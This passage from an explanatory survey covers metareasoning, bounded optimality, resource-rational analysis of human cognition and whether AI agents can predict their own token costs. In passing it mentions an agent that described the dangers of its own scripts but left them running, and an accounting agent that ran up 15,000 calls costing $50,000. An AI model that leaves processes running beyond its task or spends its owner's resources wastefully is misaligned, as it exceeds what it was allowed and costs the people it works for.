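Hay and colleagues propose a better approximation, the blinkered policy, which looks any number of steps ahead but considers computations about only one option at a time. This is enough to solve the two-bit example, because both bits concern B. For Go, they used a rougher estimate of the value of further simulated games. Their program stopped simulating when that estimate fell below a threshold and saved its unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move on a small board, it won 64% of its games against the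 standard method. Saving helped most with medium-sized budgets. Stopping early led to poor moves when simulations were scarce, and later moves gained little from extra simulations when the budget was already large.

The Go program also suggests how to value computation when an agent has a fixed budget but isn't charged for what it uses. Running a simulation now gives up whatever it would have been worth on a later move. An agent with a fixed number of tokens for a day's work could value them in the same way, if it had some idea of what work the rest of the day would bring.

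### Learning which computations to perform

Finding the best policy exactly usually takes too much computing to be practical. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, approximate it with a method called Bayesian metalevel policy search (BMPS). They start from two quantities that are easier to calculate. The one-step gain is what the decision gains if the agent acts straight after the computation, and it is the least that further thinking can be worth before costs. The value of perfect information is the most it can be worth. Between them lies the value of knowing everything about the part of the problem that the computation concerns. BMPS combines these into an estimate:

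VOC ≈ *w*₁ × one-step gain + *w*₂ × value of perfect information + *w*₃ × value of perfect information about the relevant part − *w*₄ × cost

The first three weights add up to 1. The fourth is at least 1, and can be larger to account for later computations. For the first reading in the two-bit example, the one-step gain is 0 and perfect information is worth 3. If *w*₂ is 1, *w*₄ is 2 and the other weights are 0, the estimate is 3 − 2 = 1, which is the correct value.

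To find good weights during training, the program tries one set on many simulated decisions, records the average result after costs, and uses the results so far to choose the next set. It needs few attempts because only three weights can vary freely.

Callaway and colleagues tested BMPS on three kinds of problem. In the simplest, the agent had to predict one of two outcomes and could first gather up to 29 pieces of evidence, each at a cost. BMPS came within 5.2% of the best possible score at every cost, and did 20% better than the one-step rule on average. They also found the weights that best matched the true value of a computation. At a cost of 0.001, the best match gave most weight to the value of perfect information and multiplied the cost by 4.5. At 0.1, it reduced to the one-step rule, presumably because a second computation is rarely worthwhile at that cost.

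The other two problems were choosing among two to five options by simulating them, and planning a route through a branching tree by looking up the rewards along it. The scores are averages after subtracting the cost of thinking, and the planning scores are per step of the route.

| Method | Choosing among options | Planning a route |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible policy | 0.660 | Not calculated for larger trees |
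| Blinkered policy | 0.656 | 0.368 (adapted version) |
| BMPS | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| One-step rule | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Thinking for as long as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

Thinking for as long as possible gave the worst result on both problems, and in planning its cost exceeded the reward from the route. Callaway and colleagues trained a general-purpose neural network on the first problem, but it scored only 0.58 after more than 200,000 practice decisions, far more than BMPS needed. Much of BMPS's success therefore probably comes from its well-chosen quantities.

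These are small problems with known probabilities. The method assumes that the agent knows exactly how likely each result of a computation is and how that result would change its beliefs. A coding agent about to run a test suite doesn't know this. The time needed to calculate the value of perfect information exactly also grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

### The regress objection

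Deciding how much to think also takes time, and an agent could deliberate about how much time to spend on that decision. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) illustrates this regress with a person deciding how much to save for retirement. The person can also decide how to deliberate about saving, how to choose a way of deliberating, and so on without end. It is then unclear whether the problem can be described completely, and each added level looks less like a problem that a limited mind could face.

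Some theorists have tried to solve the whole infinite series at once. Thorstad notes that Philippe Mongin found a solution only for agents whose deliberation produces the same action in every circumstance, which would make deliberating pointless. Thorstad prefers to treat each level as a separate problem with its own best answer. At a high enough level, the best answer may be not to deliberate at all, because deliberating would use too many resources and be too unreliable.

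Computer scientists have a more practical reply, which is to do most of the metareasoning in advance. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and action under scarce resources*, proposed analysing past problem-solving offline to guide a program's decisions in real time. Horvitz and Breese add a fixed amount of time for working out when to stop, which in their example is 0.01 seconds, compared with 9.16 seconds spent on the problem itself.

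Callaway and colleagues tested the reply in a simulated emergency. An official has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado, and each weather simulation of one city takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The penalty is 1 for an unnecessary evacuation and 20 for failing to evacuate a badly hit city. BMPS needed 1 to 3 milliseconds to choose each simulation. Callaway and colleagues counted each choice as 3.6 seconds, over a thousand times as long, and all the choices together still took no longer than one simulation. However long each simulation took, BMPS led to better decisions than dividing the simulations evenly among the cities. Further tests showed that metareasoning remains useful as long as it takes much less time than the computations it selects.

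Metareasoning takes much more computation when a full language model plans its own work. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), an agent that explicitly reasoned about which work to do next outperformed direct control in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, across four benchmarks and three leading models. The agent used computation better, but it also used more of its allowance, so this approach would not necessarily lower its owner's bill.

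Callaway and colleagues leave training time out of their tornado calculation. Learning a policy in advance moves part of the computation into training but doesn't eliminate it, and someone still has to decide how long to train. The developer pays for training only once, though. If training costs $10,000 and saves five cents a run, it recovers its cost after 200,000 runs, provided that later tasks resemble those in training. A developer who counts costs this way compares whole programs by how well they perform on a given machine, which is the idea behind bounded optimality.

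## The best program for a limited machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995) formally defined bounded optimality in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They arrived at the definition by comparing four standards for a rational agent and finding that limited machines cannot usefully aim for the first three.

### Four standards of rationality

The standards are easiest to compare in tournament chess, where each player has a clock and loses if it runs out.

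| Standard | What the agent must do | In chess |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Take the action with the highest expected utility at every instant | Play the best move without needing time to find it |
| Calculative rationality | Eventually return the action that was best when it started thinking | Find the right move, perhaps 10⁵⁰ times too late |
| Metalevel rationality | Choose the best combination of computations and action for each decision | Examine only the lines of play most worth examining, although finding them also takes time |
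| Bounded optimality | Run the program that does best on average among all those the machine can run | Play as well as any program could on that computer |

The value of a computation belongs to the third standard, whose weakness is the regress described above. Bounded optimality avoids the regress by comparing whole programs. The time a program spends deciding what to think about counts toward its total running time and lowers its score.

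A single action therefore can't be called rational or irrational by itself. Russell (2017) argues in *Defining Intelligence* that for a limited system, it only makes sense to ask which configuration does best on average. An agent that occasionally rereads a file for no reason may still be running the best available program, if checking for needless rereads would take more computing than the rereads do. The accounting agent's 15,000 calls are much harder to excuse, because counting retries takes almost no computing.

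### The definition

A bounded-optimal program is

*l*_opt = the program *l* in *L*_M that makes *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) as large as possible

Here *M* is the machine, such as a particular personal computer, and *L*_M is the set of all programs that can run on it. **E** is the set of environments the agent might face, with a probability for each. In chess, it could be games against various grandmasters under tournament rules. *V* is the program's expected utility:

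*V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) = Σ *p*(*E*) × *U*(what happens when *l* runs on *M* in *E*)

The sum covers every environment *E* in the set, *p*(*E*) is the probability of *E*, and *U* is a number that the designer assigns to the whole course of events. The program need not contain or calculate *U*.

The formula has no separate term for thinking time. The machine runs the program one step at a time, and the world keeps changing between steps. A program that thinks for too long runs out of time, and the worse result lowers *U*. Perfect rationality, by contrast, means choosing the best of all conceivable ways to respond to events, including many that no program on *M* could produce in time.

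A best program always exists, because a finite machine can run only finitely many programs. But eight megabytes of memory can hold any of 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian say they cannot yet name the best one for chess.

The limit can also be on memory, and it can change which behaviour is best. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would gain from cooperating. If they play a fixed number of rounds and have unlimited computing power, betrayal is the only stable outcome. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman that players with limited memory can reach a stable outcome in which they mostly cooperate.

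### Sorting mail against the clock

To show that it is possible to find such a program, Russell and Subramanian work through the example of a machine that sorts letters into bins by address. The machine must route or reject each letter before the next one arrives, or the letters jam. Its program is a list of decision rules, such as neural networks of different sizes. Each rule has a running time and a quality, which here is its chance of choosing the right bin. The machine runs the rules in order. When the next letter arrives, or the list ends, it follows the best rule that has finished.

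If the next letter's arrival time is known in advance, the best program is the single most accurate rule that can finish in time. If there is no deadline but each second of running time lowers the program's value by a fixed amount *c*, the best program is the single rule with the highest quality minus *c* times its running time. Another rule would only take up time, since the machine follows just one.

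Lists of rules are useful when the deadline is uncertain. Each rule in a list adds its improvement in quality over the previous rule, multiplied by the chance that it finishes before the next letter arrives. In the paper's example, a fast rule has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, a medium rule has 0.5 and takes 5, and a slow rule has 0.7 and takes 7. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The medium rule alone is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and running the fast rule before it gives the same value, 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.25. The table adds a variant in which the fast rule takes 1 second.

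| Program | Value if the fast rule takes 2 seconds | Value if it takes 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| Fast rule only | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Medium rule only | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Slow rule only | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Fast, then medium | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Fast, then slow | 0.21 | 0.28 |

With the paper's numbers, the list only ties with the medium rule, because running the fast rule first delays the better answer too much. With a quicker first rule, the list outperforms the medium rule by a fifth.

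Russell and Subramanian give an algorithm that builds the best list for any distribution of arrival times. They tested it in a simulation with 40 networks, whose accuracy rose with running time *t* as 1 − e^(−0.9*t*). At the machine's best speed, about six letters a minute, the best list outperformed the best single network by about 7% on the same hardware. The gain came from rejecting fewer letters, because a short network run first usually has an answer ready when the next letter comes early. The advantage grew as arrival times became less regular.

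Unlike many AI agents, the sorter can detect the next letter arriving and still act on its best answer so far. Russell and Subramanian leave out deadlines that come without warning, such as a hard cap that stops an agent halfway through an edit. An agent facing such a cap has to keep its work usable as it goes.

### Matching the best program on a faster machine

Even a small improvement in a program's code can cost a rival the title of best program, which makes strict bounded optimality hard to prove for anything complicated. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program *l* meets it if there are a constant *k* and a problem size *n*₀ such that, for every rival program *l*′ and every size *n* above *n*₀,

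*V*\*(*l*, *kM*, *n*) ≥ *V*\*(*l*′, *M*, *n*)

*V*\* is a program's worst result in any environment of complexity *n*, and *kM* is the machine *M* made *k* times faster. The program must do at least as well on the faster machine as any rival does on the original, and the same speed-up must be enough for every large problem.

In sorting, for example, a program that takes three times as many steps as the best one meets the standard with *k* = 3, but one whose steps grow with the square of the list's length fails. The best methods need only about *n* log *n* steps, so the slower program takes about 100 times as many for a thousand items and 50,000 times as many for a million, and no fixed *k* is large enough for every list. Russell and Subramanian prove that the usual definition of an efficient algorithm is a special case of theirs. Their definition speeds up the machine instead of allowing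 more time because the program itself controls when it stops.

The looser standard suits a theorist better than an owner who pays by the token. A program that passes with *k* = 4 may need four times the computing to get the same result, which could quadruple the owner's bill.

### Algorithms that need to know their time in advance

The sorter's list of rules always has its best answer so far available, but many algorithms do not work that way. In *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002) distinguish interruptible algorithms from fixed-time ones, which they call contract algorithms. An interruptible algorithm can return an answer whenever someone stops it. One example is hill climbing, which keeps making small improvements to a solution. A fixed-time algorithm must be given its running time at the start and may have no answer until that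 time is up. Fixed-time algorithms are often easier to design, but they are little use when nobody knows the deadline.

Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein proposed a way round this in 1991. The machine runs the fixed-time algorithm for 1 unit of time, then restarts it with 2 units, then 4, then 8, and so on. If someone interrupts it, it returns the answer from the longest run it has completed. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run ends.

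| Run in progress | Time when it would end | Longest completed run | Time used ÷ longest completed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 31 | 8 | 3.875 |

In general, a run of 2^*i* units ends at time 2^(*i*+1) − 1, and the longest run completed before it took 2^(*i*−1). The ratio of these two times is 4 − 1/2^(*i*−1), which approaches 4 but never reaches it. So an interrupted machine always has an answer at least as good as the algorithm would have produced in a quarter of the time if it had known the deadline. Just before time 15, for example, the machine has spent 4 units on the run that produced its best answer, 3 on shorter runs that it no longer needs, and 8 on a run that will produce nothing if interrupted.

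Doubling the run length each time minimizes the worst-case loss. If each run is *r* times as long as the last, that loss approaches *r*²/(*r* − 1), which is 4.5 for *r* = 1.5, 4 for *r* = 2 and 4.5 for *r* = 3. Bernstein and colleagues credit Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, with proving that no schedule on a single processor, even an irregular one, has a worst case below 4.

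Running several processors in parallel can reduce the delay. Bernstein and colleagues prove that the smallest possible loss with *m* processors is (*m* + 1)^((*m*+1)/*m*)/*m*, which is about 2.6 for two processors and 2.1 for three. This saves time but not money, because two processors running for 2.6 times as long as one well-timed run use 5.2 times as much computing, compared with 4 times for a single processor.

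Russell and Subramanian use the same construction to build what they call a universal program, which doesn't need to know its deadline in advance. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 time unit, then the best for 2, 4, 8 and so on. On a machine about four times faster, it does at least as well as a program designed for the actual deadline.

The universal program needs to be told when to stop. If a signal marks the deadline, it can stop then. If time instead costs money, the program would keep doubling forever, so the designer must set a target quality at which it stops. That target depends on the price of time, which the program cannot work out.

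An owner could use doubling with an AI agent when nobody knows how many tokens a task needs. The agent would start with a limit of 10,000 tokens, then start over with 20,000, then 40,000, and so on until it succeeds. If the task takes *N* tokens, the failed runs use less than 2*N* in total and the successful run uses *N*, so the owner pays for less than three times the necessary amount. With a fixed-time algorithm, the total can approach four times the necessary amount, because the algorithm uses its full allowance even on the successful run, while an agent can stop once it has finished. The threefold limit holds only if the agent needs the same number of tokens every time, and real agents vary. If the task is impossible, the agent will keep starting over with larger limits unless the owner caps the total.

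Some language models are already roughly interruptible within a single answer. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, stopped several open models partway through their reasoning on mathematics and programming problems and made them answer at once. Accuracy generally rose the later the interruption came, as expected of an interruptible algorithm. On hard problems, however, models stopped early often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could become ten times longer than usual. An agent working on files is often closer to the fixed-time kind, because a half-rewritten program may not run.

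### Where the definition falls short

The best program may do no metareasoning at all. The sorter's designer compared the value of another network with the time it takes once, in advance, so the machine just runs down a list. Similarly, the best program for an AI agent might simply have good habits, such as giving up after three failures or cleaning up its background processes. An owner therefore cannot judge how well an agent handles resources by whether it talks about them. In the laboratory experiment, one agent accurately described the dangers of its own scripts but left them running.

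The best program also depends on which environments the designer expects. In the mail-sorting example, the fast-then-medium list is among the best programs when the next letter may come at any time within 10 seconds. If letters come every 20 seconds, it scores 0.5, while the slow rule scores 0.7. Das, a computer scientist who favours bounded optimality as a goal for designers, calls the choice of expected problems an open question. This choice matters a good deal for agents that take messages from strangers. A program can have an excellent average on ordinary requests but no defence against someone who tries to waste its owner's money, because such requests were rare or absent in the set **E**. Attackers can also change what they ask once they see how the agent responds, so past requests may be a poor guide to future ones.

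Finally, the definition identifies the best program but gives no way to find it. Das notes that designing such a program is usually intractable even when the expected problems are known. The mail sorter is an exception because its programs are short lists of ready-made rules with known qualities. Russell and Subramanian expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for larger classes of program, and thought learning would play a large part in the search.

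They took a first step by letting the sorter's designer learn the rules from examples. Suppose each learned rule is within ε of the best rule with the same running time, and each estimate of a rule's quality is within ε_q of the truth. The resulting program falls short of the best one by at most ε + 2ε_q. If ε is 0.02 and ε_q is 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.04. This bound holds with high probability if future letters resemble those in training.

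### Training as a search for the program

Reinforcement learning under a resource limit can be read as a much larger search of the same kind. In this interpretation, the trained model and its harness are the program *l*, the hardware and the context window are part of the machine *M*, the training tasks are the environments **E**, and the average reward is *V*. If the reward falls as the agent uses more tokens, the owner's prices are part of *U*. No theorem guarantees that training finds the best program or even comes close. Training adjusts one model in small steps, so it explores only a tiny part of *L*_M and can settle on a mediocre policy.

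The parallel is closest when the limit varies during training. In *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They cut off its reasoning at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens and made it answer each time. The reward was the sum of the four scores, each weighted by the probability of that budget. The value of a list for the mail sorter is calculated the same way, by adding up the quality of the answer available at each possible deadline, weighted by the probability of that deadline.

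The trained model was more accurate than one trained with a standard method at every budget. Uncertain deadlines explain only part of this. A version trained only for the 8,000-token budget also beat the standard method at every budget, because of other changes in the training. But the version that gave all four budgets equal weight did best when budgets were small, as the theory would predict.

*Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) criticises this method for keeping the mix of budgets fixed while the model's abilities change. This is a fair criticism of the training process, since easier limits may help a model at first. Under the bounded-optimality interpretation, though, the probabilities of different budgets describe the work the agent will face. A developer can vary the mix during training, but the final mix should match the budgets owners will allow.

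Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for some tasks a policy with less computing time can match the best policy on every training example and still do arbitrarily worse on longer problems. Without enough time to carry out the correct method, the policy can at best learn shortcuts that happen to work on short problems. The proof shows only that such tasks exist, but it means that a developer who trains an agent on short jobs under a tight computing limit could get a program that is the best possible for those jobs and unreliable on long ones, where exceeding the budget does the most harm.

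## How people ration thought, according to cognitive science

Russell and Subramanian defined bounded optimality for designers of machines, but psychologists have since used it to study human minds. From the 1970s, researchers documented dozens of cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from logic, probability theory or expected utility. Many concluded that people are irrational. Resource rationality is the rival hypothesis that minds make the best use of limited time, attention and memory. Thomas Griffiths, Falk Lieder and Noah Goodman set out the approach in 2015, and Lieder and Griffiths developed it into a general research method in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020).

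### The best strategy for a limited mind

Lieder and Griffiths define the best strategy for a single decision or judgment as

*h*\* = the strategy *h* in *H*_B that makes E[*u*(result)] − E[cost(*t*_h, *ρ*, *λ*)] as large as possible

*H*_B is the set of strategies a brain *B* can carry out, and *u*(result) is the value of the decision a strategy leads to. The cost depends on how long the strategy takes (*t*_h), how much of the mind's resources it uses (*ρ*), and what those resources would be worth elsewhere per unit of time (*λ*). E is an average, as before.

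Suppose a shopper can compare prices in 10 seconds and make a choice worth $8 on average, or think for three minutes about how each product would be used and make a choice worth $9. If a minute of thought is worth 30 cents when spent on something else, the longer method is better, yielding $8.10 after subtracting the value of the time, compared with $7.95. If a minute is worth 60 cents, comparing prices is better, yielding $7.90 compared with $7.20.

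This formula scores a single decision, unlike Russell and Subramanian's, so it needs a separate term for what that decision takes away from later decisions.

Lieder and Griffiths suggest that evolution and learning have already found good strategies for most decisions, so people like the shopper can usually follow a simple rule instead of solving the formula, much as the mail sorter runs down its list. They also give a version of the formula that averages over every environment consistent with what a person has learned so far.

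To study a mental ability, a researcher first states the problem it solves and what a perfect solution would be. The researcher then proposes which operations the mind can use and what resources each one requires, derives the best strategy from those assumptions, and compares its predictions with what people do. If they differ, the researcher revises the problem or the proposed resource requirements and repeats the process.

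### How many mental samples to take

People often seem to decide by imagining only one or a few possibilities. In one study, participants estimated the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to the best estimate from real baking times, but individual answers varied about as much as the plausible baking times, as though each person had thought of only one or two cakes. In *One and Done?* (2014), Vul, Goodman and colleagues calculated how much accuracy people lose by deciding this way.

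Suppose a driver must choose between a bridge and a tunnel, and everything the driver knows implies a 70% chance that the bridge is faster. Always choosing the bridge would be right 70% of the time. A driver who cannot work out that probability might imagine the traffic several times and follow the majority. Each imagined case, or sample, favours the bridge with probability 0.7. If *q* is the chance that most samples favour the bridge, the driver is right with probability

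*q* × 0.7 + (1 − *q*) × 0.3

| Samples | Chance of choosing the bridge (*q*) | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 3 | 78% | 61% |
| 5 | 84% | 63% |
| No limit | 100% | 70% |

The first sample adds eight percentage points, the next two together add about three, and the two after that add about two. A second sample adds nothing by itself, since it either agrees with the first or produces a tie.

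Whether the later samples are worth taking depends on how long they delay the next decision. Vul and colleagues consider a person who makes many decisions in a row, gaining 1 for each right answer and losing 1 for each wrong one. In the driver's case, taking one sample gains the most per minute if acting on a decision takes less than about 3.8 times as long as imagining a sample. This case is unfavourable to quick decisions because extra samples help most when the probability is around 70%. They help less near 50%, where there is little to learn, and near 100%, where one sample is nearly always right. Averaged over all probabilities, one sample is best if acting takes less than about ten times as long as imagining a sample.

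The result depends on people always having another decision to make. Someone who faces a single important choice and has nothing else to do should take many more samples.

Vul and colleagues also tested whether people think more when more is at stake, using 25 earlier studies of probability matching. If one of two levers pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, people tend to pull the better one about 70% of the time instead of always. Deciding by one sample would produce this behaviour, which wins 58% of the time, while always pulling the better lever wins 70%. For each study, Vul and colleagues calculated how many cents a participant lost by matching and how many samples the participants' choices implied. The two were correlated at 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). This is moderate support for the prediction, because the studies differed in many other ways and nobody observed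 the samples directly.

### Stopping too early and too late

Anchoring is a bias in which the first number a person considers pulls their final estimate towards it. The traditional explanation is that people start from that number and stop adjusting too soon. Lieder and Griffiths describe a model in which people stop when another adjustment would no longer be worth the time.

Suppose a person's first guess is 32 units from the best estimate, each adjustment halves the distance, and each unit of error costs a cent. The first adjustment saves 16 cents, the second 8, the third 4 and the fourth 2. If an adjustment takes 3 cents' worth of time, the person should make three and stop 4 units short. If it takes 10 cents' worth, the person should make one and stop 16 units short. Both answers are biased towards the first guess, and the bias is larger when time is more valuable.

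In the anchoring model that Lieder and Griffiths describe, the mind proposes changes to its current guess and accepts or rejects them at random, according to a rule that would eventually reach the best estimate. They report that many anchoring biases are consistent with stopping this process at the best time. But researchers can't rule out that people stop too soon unless they know how much time or effort each adjustment takes.

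People can also think for too long. In a common type of experiment, participants watch moving dots and take as long as they like to judge whether more are going left or right. Researchers can calculate how much evidence a participant should gather to earn the most points per second, which gives them a definite standard for comparison. Participants typically gather more evidence than that.

### Watching people gather information

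Thinking is easier to study when people have to do part of it on a screen. In one experiment, participants chose among several bets whose payoffs depended on events such as drawing a brown ball from an urn. They knew how likely each event was but had to click to see what each bet would pay.

Lieder and colleagues used a computer to derive the best strategy for this task from the assumed costs. For low-stakes decisions in which one event was much more likely than the others, it produced a rule that psychologists had not described before. The person looks only at the payoffs for the most likely event, one bet at a time, and chooses the first bet whose payoff is high enough, such as 22 cents. A follow-up experiment confirmed that people use this rule specifically when it is the best strategy. This is stronger evidence than the anchoring model provides, because the theory predicted a behaviour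 that nobody had been trying to explain.

Related experiments study planning by having people pay to reveal information about possible routes. Lieder and Griffiths report that people achieved about 86% of the best balance between the quality of their decisions and the time they spent, but their individual planning steps matched the best strategy only about 55% of the time. Evidently many steps were almost as good as the best one, so a high score is weak evidence that someone follows the best strategy. People did change their strategies between environments as the theory predicted, and they settled for less as they gathered more information.

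Oh and Gobet describe a later model, published in 2024, that applies the same reasoning to recalling a fact. Most people know the feeling that a name is in their memory even though they cannot produce it. The model treats this feeling as an estimate of whether further searching will succeed, so the person continues when the answer is probably there and gives up early when it probably isn't.

### The objection that any behaviour can look optimal

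The journal published Lieder and Griffiths's article with commentaries from other researchers, several of whom worried that researchers can choose the constraints too freely. Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs wrote that the approach "fails to constrain what counts as a constraint". Models of decisions limit time, models of memory limit storage, and models of language limit the effort of communicating. With so much choice, a researcher might find a constraint that makes almost any behaviour look optimal.

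The sampling example shows how this could happen. Say a researcher finds that drivers facing the 70% choice take three samples. Three is optimal if acting takes between about 3.8 and 7.7 times as long as sampling, so the researcher could conclude that the ratio lies in this range and that the drivers are resource-rational. If they had taken five samples, a ratio between 7.7 and about 13 would have made that optimal. The theory can fail only if the researcher measures the ratio independently. If acting took thirty times as long as sampling, for example, three samples would be too few.

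Bates, Sims and Jacobs propose using only one kind of limit, on how much information a mental process can carry. In their reply, Lieder and Griffiths agree that this could unify models of how the mind represents things, but argue that some limits are on computation instead and that time and memory are different resources.

Lieder and Griffiths mainly answer that researchers should independently measure the mental resources that thinking uses, for example with tests of processing speed or memory capacity. When that is impossible, researchers should judge a model by whether it predicts behaviour it was not designed to explain, and later test its assumptions about resource use. The rule for choosing bets does predict such behaviour. But Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that researchers often have to estimate resource use from behaviour, which can make the models hard to refute in practice. Their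 answer is therefore a good standard for future studies but only a partial defence of existing ones.

Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus object that people sometimes make terrible trade-offs, such as risking their lives for a selfie, and that parachutists have forgotten to pull their ripcords. Lieder and Griffiths reply that a strategy should be judged by its average result over all the situations a person might meet, so single failures do not refute the theory. They are right, but a critic then needs to establish how often a strategy fails and what it saves the rest of the time, which is much harder than finding an anecdote.

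Another exchange concerned three boxes, one weighing 250 grams and two weighing 30 grams each. People who lift the heavy box alone report that it feels heavier than all three together, which Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues consider impossible to explain as rational inference. Lieder and Griffiths reproduce the illusion with a model that estimates weight from uncertain impressions of volume and density, given suitable expectations about both. Their explanation may be right, but they chose those expectations after learning of the illusion, and their critics were worried about this kind of freedom in choosing assumptions.

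Lieder and Griffiths use the best strategy as a starting point for finding out what the mind does. They expect people to fall short of it, and say they are not trying to prove people rational.

### Applying the method to AI agents

An AI developer can follow the same steps to derive a stopping rule. The developer sets a penalty for each operation, such as reading a file, running a test or prompting the model for another draft, then derives or learns the rule that does best on average and checks it on real tasks. Callaway and colleagues did this for small problems when they trained their program to stop gathering evidence. The resulting rule can be as simple as the one for choosing bets, which people can use without doing any calculation.

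It is much easier to put a price on an agent's thinking than on a person's, because an owner can often count the tokens and look up their price, while a psychologist has to infer what a second of attention is worth. Nobody could defend the accounting agent's 15,000 calls by supposing that each one was nearly free, because the bill shows otherwise. But someone could still assume a convenient value for the result, and call the $50,000 well spent by supposing that repairing the record was worth $60,000.

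There is also less reason to expect an agent's existing habits to be efficient. Resource rationality assumes that evolution or experience has penalised wasteful thinking. Lieder and Griffiths note that this pressure has little effect on abilities that don't affect a person's rewards or survival. If developers reward an agent only for correct answers, it is under similarly little pressure to use tokens efficiently.

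The best number of samples for an agent to draw depends on whether its owner is short of time or money, because drawing five at once takes little more time than drawing one but uses about five times as many output tokens. Extra samples also help only if the model's beliefs are reasonably accurate. If each independent sample has a 70% chance of favouring the wrong answer, a majority of five will be wrong 84% of the time.

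A meter shows only what an agent has already used. The agent or its developer has to predict how much each strategy would use on average before the agent can use the formula to choose one.

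## Whether agents can predict what a task will cost

An agent deciding whether to start a task needs to forecast the resources it will use, and one deciding whether to continue needs to forecast how much more the task will take. Since early 2026, researchers have tested agents on both, mostly with software problems, and have looked for other ways to make the forecasts when agents make them poorly.

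### How much of the cost is chance

A perfect forecast is impossible because the same agent's costs vary between runs of the same task. Smékal (2026) measured this variation in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* by running Kimi K3 15 times in each of many settings on five software problems. The typical spread was a factor of 1.34, so if a task usually costs $1, about two thirds of its runs would cost between $0.75 and $1.34. The cheapest and most expensive of four runs would differ by a factor of about 1.8, close to the twofold difference that Bai and colleagues found with older models. Rewording the instructions did not change the spread, but cutting a detailed specification to a short description raised the average cost by 30%.

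Unfamiliarity with a task causes more prediction error than random variation between runs. When Smékal predicted the cost of one task from the other four, the median error was 161%. One trial run at the lowest reasoning setting, which cost 11 cents, cut the error to 36%, and ten trial runs cut it to 25%. But a trial run is a complete attempt, and Kimi K3 usually solved these problems, so a trial is more useful to an owner planning many runs than to one who needs the job done once.

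Human ratings of a task's difficulty only weakly predict how many tokens an agent will use on it. Bai and colleagues compared token use with engineers' estimates of how long each problem would take a developer, and found a rank correlation of only 0.32. Nearly 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

### Estimates before the work starts

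Bai and colleagues also asked eight models, the newest being GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro from late 2025, to estimate their own token use before starting. Each agent could read the code and run commands, but had to return an estimate instead of a fix. The best correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which means those estimates accounted for about 15% of the variation between problems.

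All eight models underestimated their token use, and they were furthest off on input tokens, which ran into the millions. One possible reason is that their estimates include the files they will read and the edits they will make, but not the whole history that the harness resends at every turn. The prompt included a worked example with an answer of about 1.3 million tokens. This might have biased the estimates, but Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 underestimated by even more without it.

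An estimate uses tokens too. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on estimating as on the task itself, which defeats the purpose. Sonnet 4.5 used about a third as many tokens on estimating as on the task, and GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many.

### Asking again at every turn

A project manager revises a schedule as work proceeds, and an agent could do the same with its budget. Lin and colleagues tested this in *BAGEN*, using a procedure with three steps:

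1. The agent attempts a task with no budget constraint, and the researchers record what it uses at each turn.
2. They replay the record up to a given turn, add a summary of the resources used so far, and state a budget.
3. They ask the same model for a lower and an upper bound on what it still needs, or the answer "impossible" if it can no longer finish within the budget.

They repeat the last two steps for every turn except the final one. They ask during a replay so that the tokens used for estimating don't count toward the task's total.

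For a run that succeeded, let *R* be the true remaining cost and let *L* and *H* be the bounds. The score is

*S* = 1 − (*H* − *L*)/*R* if *R* lies between *L* and *H*, and 0 otherwise

The score cannot go below 0, and a wrong answer of "impossible" also scores 0. If the task actually uses 2,000 tokens, the interval from 1,500 to 2,500 scores 1 − 1,000/2,000 = 0.5. The interval from 1,900 to 2,100 scores 0.9, but the interval from 2,100 to 2,200 scores 0 because it does not contain 2,000.

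This formula favours narrow intervals over cautious ones. Suppose costs vary as much as in Smékal's runs and follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. An interval that contains the true cost 90% of the time is then about as wide as the typical cost, so it scores nothing when the run is typical. A forecaster who knew the exact distribution would score best, about 0.3 on average, with an interval that contains the true cost only about 55% of the time. A low score or hit rate (the share of intervals that contain the true cost) can therefore reflect chance and the scoring rule as well as poor judgment.

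Lin and colleagues used four environments and five models: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 Instant and Qwen3-235B. All five were available by April 2026 and ran with little or no reasoning before each answer. The table gives the range across the models.

| Environment | Task | Budget | Success rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Push two boxes to their targets on a grid | 2,500 tokens | 7–56% | 9–46% |
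| Search-R1 | Answer questions that need several searches | 3,500 tokens | 35–76% | 0–37% |
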